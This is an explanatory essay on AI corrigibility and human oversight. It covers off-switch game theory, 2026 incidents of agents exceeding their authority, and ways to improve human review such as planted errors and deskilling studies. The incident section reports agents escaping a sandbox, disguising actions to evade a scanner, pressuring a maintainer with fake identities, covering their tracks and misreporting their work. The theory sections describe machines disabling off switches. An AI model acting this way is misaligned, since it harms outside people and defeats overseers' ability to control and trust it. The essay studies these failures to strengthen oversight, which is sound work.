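Deference isn't always desirable. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off, because the car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge how well the car is doing it. Designers also can't simply make a machine as uncertain as possible to get it to defer. In simulations, exaggerated uncertainty strengthened the machine's incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

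### Fully updated deference

The incentive to defer shrinks as the machine learns. Suppose the machine in the example learns enough from past decisions to put the chance of a good action at 99% instead of 70%. Acting is now worth 9.7 and deferring to a perfect judge is worth 9.9, a gain of only 0.2. If the person errs at rate e, deferring beats acting only while e is below about 2%. The person must now be far more accurate for deferring to be worthwhile, even though their judgment is no worse than before.

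This objection is called the problem of "fully updated deference". A machine that defers to people in order to learn what they want could observe them until it has nothing more to learn, and then ignore them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their game, in which the person's use of the switch is the machine's only source of information about U. If the machine had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn about U from them and decide for itself.

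The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the dispute between Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which raised the objection. It imagines a machine that is convinced people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour but unsure which colour that is. The machine is uncertain about human wishes, as the theory requires, and would benefit from asking about the colour, but the answer wouldn't stop it from filling the universe with paperclips.

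Defenders of the uncertainty approach reply that a machine which has correctly learned what people want no longer needs to defer, because it will do what they would have approved. They say the danger is that it learns the wrong thing, and the remedy is to improve how it learns. Critics want an off switch that works when that remedy has failed. The defenders' reply is reasonable for an ideal machine, but it is little help to an operator who is trying to stop a real one and can't tell whether it learned correctly.

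### An error in the goal

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a machine infers a person's goal from what the person does. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that one programming error can remove the machine's incentive to obey.

In Carey's example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the person's preferences. In 10% of cases, the programmers have made a sign error, so the machine calculates +54 where the true value is −50.

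The faulty machine is just as uncertain about the person's preferences as a working one. But it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, both more than 1. No instruction from the person can change its choice, so the instruction has no value to it. The sign error and the bad preference occur together in 5% of cases and contribute an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the person loses on average whatever they tell the machine to do.

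Adding a shutdown option alone doesn't help, because the faulty machine calculates that carrying on is better. Hard-coding the machine to obey a shutdown order does help. The person can then order the safe action and shut the machine down if it starts the risky one, which gives an average result of +0.9. But if the machine can reach its goal by a route where the shutdown order never applies, it takes that route and the loss occurs again.

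Carey tried two ways to make a machine accept shutdown. The first, a large reward for shutting down, makes the machine stop when ordered, but also when it is working properly, so it never does anything useful. The second gives the machine exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing, which should leave it indifferent. But it then accepts shutdown if avoiding it would slightly reduce its reward, and avoids shutdown if there is a small benefit, for example because it can reuse the shutdown button's parts.

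Some researchers see a machine's willingness to disobey as an advantage, since people sometimes give bad orders. As a precaution, Milli and colleagues suggested in 2017 that the machine obey for a trial period, then keep obeying permanently if it has predicted the person's choices poorly. Carey replied that a machine can pass this test and still act wrongly. If its software treats two different actions as the same one, it will predict the person's choices perfectly but perform the wrong action every time.

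*Human Control* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, a machine that learns human preferences shuts down when it should. Among other things, the person must never request shutdown needlessly, the machine must know everything the person has observed, and its decision to shut down must take effect. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that human override hinders an agent whatever its goal, unless the agent has well-founded uncertainty about that goal and correctly models people as its source. These results make the original theorem more precise, but an emergency stop is most needed when one of the conditions fails.

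Carey concluded that a shutdown mechanism should be a small, simple module whose code engineers can verify rigorously. It should work even if the rest of the system contains serious errors, and the system should have no incentive to remove it. Checking a small module is more realistic than proving that every part of the system's goal is correct, but whether the system leaves the module in place still depends on the system's incentives.

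### Private information

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) changes the original off-switch game so that the person and the machine each know something the other doesn't. In this version, even a correctly designed machine working for a perfectly rational person can have a reason not to ask.

In the main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows the value of running the code in each.

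| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which gives her an average value of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. Now suppose the assistant asks only about the newer code and runs the older code without asking, which bypasses her in half the cases. If she answers as before, her average value rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

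The result depends on what the person and the assistant each know. The assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and it never needs to ask if it already knows everything she does. The assistant could also tell her which code it has. If it can pass on everything it has observed, always deferring is again among the best policies.

Partly improving the person's information, however, can make the assistant ask her less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant's best policy is always to ask when she sees only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the whole number, the average value rises from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant runs one type of code without asking. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which a limited increase in what the assistant can tell her makes it ask less.

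In this game the person and the assistant share the same goal, so on average she isn't harmed when the assistant doesn't ask. But an operator who sees an agent bypass the off switch can't tell whether it knows something useful or has a faulty goal. The agents most likely to have private information are also those that act faster and see more than their supervisors. The model covers a single decision and assumes that asking has no downside, so it doesn't show how often real agents face this situation.

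### Deference as a separate goal

Several recent proposals don't rely on the agent working out that deferring is useful. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) first proves that an agent maximising a single reward can't meet all of Soares and colleagues' criteria in every setting. In the proof, the agent can either switch itself off, for a reward of zero, or permanently replace its rewards with a very high constant. Tampering therefore earns more total reward than switching off.

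Its solution is to give the agent separate goals in a strict order of priority. The agent first compares its options on the safety goals, which include deferring to humans and keeping the off switch usable. It considers the task only when choosing among options that are equally good on those goals, so no reward for finishing the task can justify disabling the switch.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts later changes to it. The paper argues that the off-switch game works only if the machine is already trying to serve a person's interests, which nobody knows how to guarantee. It also discusses the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal for an agent that compares only outcomes of the same length, and so has no reason to sacrifice anything to avoid shutdown and run longer. The paper says this approach can reduce performance and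 does not ensure corrigibility.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) doesn't require uncertainty about preferences either. It models when an agent should act alone and when a person with limited time should step in. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions the part of the usual definition that forbids an agent from causing its own shutdown. According to the paper, there is no harm in an agent encouraging people to stop it before it causes a catastrophe.

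Ranking the goals would protect against an error like Carey's in the task reward, but not against an error in the safety goals. The proofs also concern agents whose goals a designer can write down, while developers shape language models by training them. *The Veto Variable* reports the researcher Paul Christiano's argument that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could plausibly make corrigibility stable. Evidence for this has to come from how trained models behave, and in 2026 some of that behaviour was discouraging.

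### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) explains why the company paused internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models would stop and return to the user when they hit a restriction in their sandbox, the closed environment that limits what an agent can reach, but the new model often kept trying.

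In one test, the user told the model to post its results only in an internal Slack channel, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a public submission on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spending about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then publishing the results. The conflict was a good reason to ask the user which instruction applied.

In another case, a security scanner blocked the model as it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem. The model disguised what it was doing to get past the scanner. It told the user this in its comments, but didn't wait for permission. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when the whole sequence would not, which is a problem for approval prompts that show one action at a time.

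OpenAI then trained the model to retain its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that tracks the whole session and can pause it until the user has reviewed it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. However, OpenAI was assessing its own safeguards on a small set of cases, and it did not report what share of the unwanted actions they caught.

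The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a more serious incident the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

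In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

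The test conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Some task instructions wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. AISI is unsure when the agents understood that their targets were real. Ten of 122 runs is about 8%, but this isn't a reliable rate even for the exercise, because one agent left instructions online that later agents found and used.

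AISI's engineers ended every run within an hour of the first alert. But the activity had begun on 25 July, and general security monitoring did not raise that alert until 28 July. No agent had asked whether it could contact outsiders, and nobody was watching the runs closely enough to intervene.

In the third case, known from press reports, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, having planned to release it in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests misreported what it had done. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch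 Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the newspaper report did not identify.

These accounts contain no failure rates, so the size of the problem is unknown. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the same model had improved on "laziness", its tendency to give up when a task became hard. Together with OpenAI's July account, this suggests that developers want two things that conflict, an agent that persists and one that stops to ask permission. An agent that gives up easily returns to its user often, if only because it is stuck. Training it to persist may make it return less often without teaching it to recognise when it needs permission.

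### Prompts that depend on the agent

An approval prompt that appears only when the agent chooses to ask can't stop an action the agent takes without asking. The three cases suggest that a persistent agent may be least likely to ask when it meets an obstacle, which is when its user most needs to hear from it.

The off-switch game offers one explanation. A machine benefits from asking a human only if the answer could improve its choice by its own measure of success. An agent that scores its options by whether they complete the task can expect to do worse if the human refuses. None of the reports shows that the agents reasoned this way, and missing or conflicting instructions may explain some of the behaviour.

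A prompt that the surrounding software enforces doesn't need the agent's cooperation, but it protects only the routes it covers. OpenAI's model found an opening in its sandbox, and AISI had left internet access open. The maintainer's refusal worked because the agent couldn't add its code without someone else's approval. AISI concluded that containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing to stay within its limits, and is adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block actions as they happen.

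The agent's own questions are still useful when it needs the answers to do its job well, as with the traveller's overnight wait. When the agent has no authority to take an action, such as publishing a company's private results, the software should withhold the necessary access until a person grants it.

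## Measures that improve human review

Even when the software enforces every refusal, review helps only if the reviewer refuses the right cases. Organisations can change what reviewers see, when they see it and how much work they get, and can help them keep the skills they need to judge it. Researchers have tested some of these measures in trials, while others are supported mainly by argument.

### Judging first

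Reviewers can record their own answer before seeing the system's, so that the system's suggestion doesn't influence it. In Agudo and colleagues' simulated criminal cases, wrong AI support reduced participants' accuracy more when they saw it before judging the case themselves.

If a recruiter gives an applicant 3 out of 10 and the hiring program then shows a 9, she can tell that either she or the program has probably missed something. Her employer can also use the record of her scores to count how often she changes a good judgement to match a bad score.

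Judging first is a form of "cognitive forcing", which means designing a task so that people have to think before they decide. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests other forms, such as letting reviewers choose when to see the AI's output, or asking "what evidence would change your mind?" before an important approval, but does not estimate how much each would help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) cites Buçinca et al. (2021) as evidence that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance.

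The main drawback of having reviewers judge a case before they see the program's answer is that it takes longer. If forming a view takes six minutes and comparing it with the program's answer takes two, a reviewer handles 7.5 cases an hour instead of 30. Users may also dislike systems that make them work harder. Judging first therefore suits serious cases and random samples better than routine approvals.

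### Explanations and evidence

Designers often assume that explanations make a system's answers easier for people to check. Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested this on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for people recruited online.

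Different groups then saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table shows how each kind of help changed accuracy, compared with no help, on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident.

| What people saw | When the fact-checker was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Better | No significant change |
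| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Better | Worse |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

People who saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict were most accurate when it was right, at about 86%, but were misled when it was wrong. Only the quotations significantly improved overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. A quotation can still be useful when the fact-checker has drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

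The quotations stopped helping as people gained practice. In a later round, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the fact-checker's full output, with its verdict and confidence, now made people less accurate than having no help. An organisation that tests a review screen on new staff should therefore test it again once they are experienced.

### Evidence the agent did not write

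People who review a software agent's work often rely on the agent's own account of what it did. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, calls this a poor substitute for a proper audit because such accounts can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Records the agent did not write, such as the harness's log of commands or the bank's record of a payment, are better evidence.

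Raw logs take a long time to read. In one example from Passi and Singh, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reviewers need a quicker check that still doesn't rely on the agent's own account of its work.

Passi and Singh observed such a check in a biology laboratory that tests agents on fruit fly data. A researcher plots the positions of a fly's left and right legs over time. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the two lines don't, he knows at a glance that something is wrong with the analysis. But the plot can still look plausible if the agent has shifted every label by one video frame.

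Reviewers can also check a whole plan or finished work instead of single actions. Claude Code users, for example, reject plans far more often than single commands. However, an agent may depart from an approved plan, and a check at the end comes too late to prevent an irreversible action.

An agent can also get a correct result with a bad method. In the same laboratory, an agent had to calculate each fly's average speed and then average across the group. It used a single fly instead, and the result passed the test because that fly happened to move at nearly the average speed. With other flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

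### A second reviewer

A second review, such as the double check on a face match, helps only if the second person catches errors the first one misses. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers share many mistakes. When they took the majority verdict from an average of 5.5 people per sentence, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 80.6%. Five people who were each right 75.1% of the time and made independent mistakes would reach the right majority verdict about 90% of the time, so some sentences probably misled most of the people who read them.

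That improvement of 5.5 percentage points required more than five times as much work. A second review is more worthwhile when reserved for a few serious decisions, especially if the second reviewer has different information. The second reviewer should also decide before seeing the first reviewer's answer, which could influence them just as a machine's suggestion does.

### Workload and the freedom to disagree

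*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends enforced breaks, shifts on long tasks, and rotation between work with and without AI. These measures could plausibly help, because Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands in longer sessions. But Anthropic did not test breaks, so its experiment cannot show how much of the lost attention a break would restore. The extra staffing is easier to estimate. If four reviewers each spend a quarter of their day on other work, the organisation needs a fifth reviewer, and sometimes a sixth, to keep up.

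Reviewers also need protection when they disagree with the system. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and separating the reviewer's job from the jobs of people who benefit from an approval. Passi and Singh want organisations to specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials or demand that it repeat the work. An employer could also require equally long explanations for approvals and refusals, so that reviewers don't approve just to avoid paperwork.

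These protections remove reasons to stay silent, but they don't help a reviewer recognise an error. They will also lead to some unnecessary refusals. If an employer punishes each one, staff will soon go back to approving everything.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers may lose the ability to judge work they no longer do, which researchers call "deskilling". The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of writing them, and who may become less able to notice what is missing.

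The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and hospitals often judge doctors by how often they find at least one. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centres that had introduced a program to mark suspicious growths on the screen. It compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the program in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

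According to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before the AI program was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was an observational study, so something other than the program may have caused the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, lists seasonal variation, longer-term trends and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations. Rosenbluth reports in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that doctors performed about twice as many colonoscopies after the program arrived, so they may have paid less attention to each one. Zhou adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

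The second group included more men, in whom doctors find adenomas more often, so this difference between the groups should have raised the detection rate. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, but not significantly, and doctors found advanced adenomas about as often as before.

A newer trial found no clear loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used a similar program. It measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

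| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided detection rate changed significantly. But the less experienced doctors may have improved through practice, which could hide a loss of skill, and some of them performed few examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the results are still consistent with a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%.

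The two studies also differ in that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the program. That would be only partly reassuring, because people oversee a system while it is in use.

A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on the study, welcomes the result but notes that it came from a single centre and that the study team included developers of the program. Together, these studies make deskilling a reasonable concern but not an established effect of using AI in colonoscopy.

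### People who never learn the skill

Experiments on learning raise a different concern, that people may never acquire a skill if AI does the work for them. Qazinform's *AI tools may weaken professional skills over time, studies suggest* describes a randomised study by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a coding task. Those who used AI averaged 50% on a later quiz about what they had learned, compared with 67% for those who worked without it. The AI users had particular trouble diagnosing errors in code, which reviewers must do.

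*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a reading experiment with 168 people. Participants who had just lost access to AI solved 76% of the remaining problems on average, compared with 89% for those who had never had it. This effect appeared within a single session and may be quite different from a lasting loss.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, and predictions based on their assisted work overestimated how well they would do alone. People chose whether to ask, so this doesn't prove that asking made them worse. But an employer who judges reviewers by their assisted work may overestimate their unassisted ability.

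### Keeping skill alive

The usual remedy for deskilling is regular practice without the system, which Bainbridge recommended for plant operators in 1983. The World Economic Forum article compares this to the requirement that pilots regularly fly without autopilot, and recommends that employers require such practice rather than leave it up to each worker.

The Polish study is a reason for caution about this remedy, because its doctors still performed some colonoscopies without AI after the program arrived. If AI did cause the drop in detection, this unaided work was not enough to prevent it. Practice may work better if people also learn what they missed, but the colonoscopy studies didn't test this.

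Unaided practice can also harm patients. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. At those rates, a doctor practising without AI would find adenomas in about eight fewer patients per 100 examinations. Doctors could instead practise on recorded examinations, where a missed growth harms nobody. In other jobs, people can practise on real cases by making their own judgement first, then seeing the machine's answer before they make a final decision.

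An organisation should preserve the skills its reviewers need to notice when the system is wrong, but not every skill is worth preserving. The physician Robert Wachter, whom Rosenbluth quotes, points out that new technologies have often made old skills obsolete without harm. The gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad replies that AI is different because it needs long-term human supervision, as its performance can change when the world around it does.

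### Two criticisms of current agents

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that current agents weaken the abilities people need to supervise them, because people receive dense output faster than they can review it, approve one request after another, and get less practice at the work itself.

They also describe a possible feedback loop in which a tired reviewer approves plans that sound fluent, and the developer uses these approvals to train the next version of the agent. That version learns to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes careless approval more likely.

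Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that people's adaptation to search engines does not show that they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise. They also argue that better explanations will not solve the problem, because people need attention and judgement to evaluate explanations, and long use of AI weakens both.

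The general warning is more convincing than the claim that oversight always has this effect, because the colonoscopy evidence is mixed and the feedback loop is a hypothesis. In Jain and colleagues' study, people got better at checking facts over several rounds, even though some had used AI help. However, they were actively judging one sentence at a time rather than watching an agent work, which may have kept their skills from declining.

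In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh criticize developers for giving users ways to intervene without giving them what they need to intervene well. They argue that users can intervene in time only if they know what the agent can do, can see what it is doing and have control over it.

They recommend that developers let users click on part of a result to see the steps that produced it, provide clear controls for limiting an agent before it starts, and show only the information that matters for the task. Before they adopt a system, organisations that deploy agents should secure the right to inspect incident records. They should also give reviewers time, training and authority, and add checks at team and organisation level.

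These recommendations would move some responsibility from the user to the people who design the agent and organise the work. They come from fieldwork, including close observation of one laboratory. Fieldwork can show how failures happen, but not how many errors each recommendation would prevent. Passi co-wrote both works, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### The case for AI-assisted review

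If people can't keep up with agents, AI could do part of the reviewing. Jain and colleagues accepted their AI fact-checker's verdict on a sentence when its confidence was above 62% and sent the other 280 sentences to people. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority verdict of the people was right 71.3% of the time.

The fact-checker alone was accurate on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when people reviewed only 15% of the sentences, and to 91.3% when they also saw the selected quotations. Human review with the quotations reduced errors from about 236 to 167.

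Each of the 280 sentences needed five or six ratings, at about 15 ratings an hour. That is roughly 100 hours of work, or an hour and a half for each error avoided. The result may also slightly overstate the benefit, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold from among those that worked best on the same sentences. But a range of thresholds gave better results than the fact-checker alone.

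An AI assistant improves human review only if it and the reviewer make different mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, and a reviewer working alone catches 60. With an AI assistant, the reviewer catches 90% of the errors the assistant flags but only 40% of those it passes as correct. If the assistant is built on the same model as the agent and flags only 20 errors, the reviewer catches 18 of those and 32 of the other 80. That total of 50 is 10 fewer than the reviewer caught alone. An assistant with different weaknesses that flags 70 errors would raise the total to 75.

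Using a model from another developer may reduce this overlap but doesn't guarantee independence. People can also share a model's blind spots, as Anthropic's testers apparently did with the commands its classifier missed. An organisation therefore needs to test the reviewer and the assistant together on known errors.

### Planted errors

One way to measure reviewers' attention is to plant known errors among real cases and count how many they catch. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi call these errors "canaries" and suggest that missed ones could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, which may signal fading attention.

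Planted errors take up some review time, and they must be harmless even if a reviewer approves them. They also let employers monitor staff, and if managers use the results to rank reviewers, the reviewers have a reason to learn what planted cases look like instead of looking for real errors.

Suppose a company mixes 200 wrong payments into its reviewers' normal work over several months, and software prevents any of them from reaching the bank. The reviewers refuse 150, so their detection rate is 150 / 200, or 75%. The usual 95% confidence interval is

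0.75 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) = 0.75 ± 0.06,

or roughly 69% to 81%. This range reflects the chance variation in a test of 200 cases. To halve its width, the company would need to plant about 800 errors.

The average may hide large differences between reviewers. If four people each saw 50 planted errors, they might have caught 48, 46, 40 and 16. The total is still 150, but payments that go to the fourth reviewer are much less protected. The formula also treats each planted error as an independent test, so it understates the uncertainty when results differ this much between only four people.

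The interval also doesn't account for differences between planted and real errors. Suppose 160 of the planted errors were obvious, such as an extra zero, and reviewers caught 144 of them (90%). The other 40 were subtle, such as a realistic invoice for work nobody did, and reviewers caught six (15%). If half of the company's real errors are subtle, and reviewers catch each type at the same rate as the planted ones, they catch 52.5% of real errors, far below the bottom of the interval.

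Planting errors also makes errors more common, so reviewers may be more alert than usual during the audit. If the company keeps planting errors permanently, the extra alertness may also help reviewers catch real errors.

Reviewers can also achieve a high detection rate by refusing too many payments. A reviewer who refused every payment would catch all 200 planted errors, so the company must also count how many correct payments its reviewers refuse.

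The company can learn about real errors by investigating a random sample of approved payments, calling suppliers and checking deliveries. This takes a lot of work when errors are rare. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong and reviewers catch 75% of those, about one approved payment in 4,000 is wrong. Collecting the errors that suppliers and auditors report later takes less work, and the company can use them as models for the next set of planted cases.
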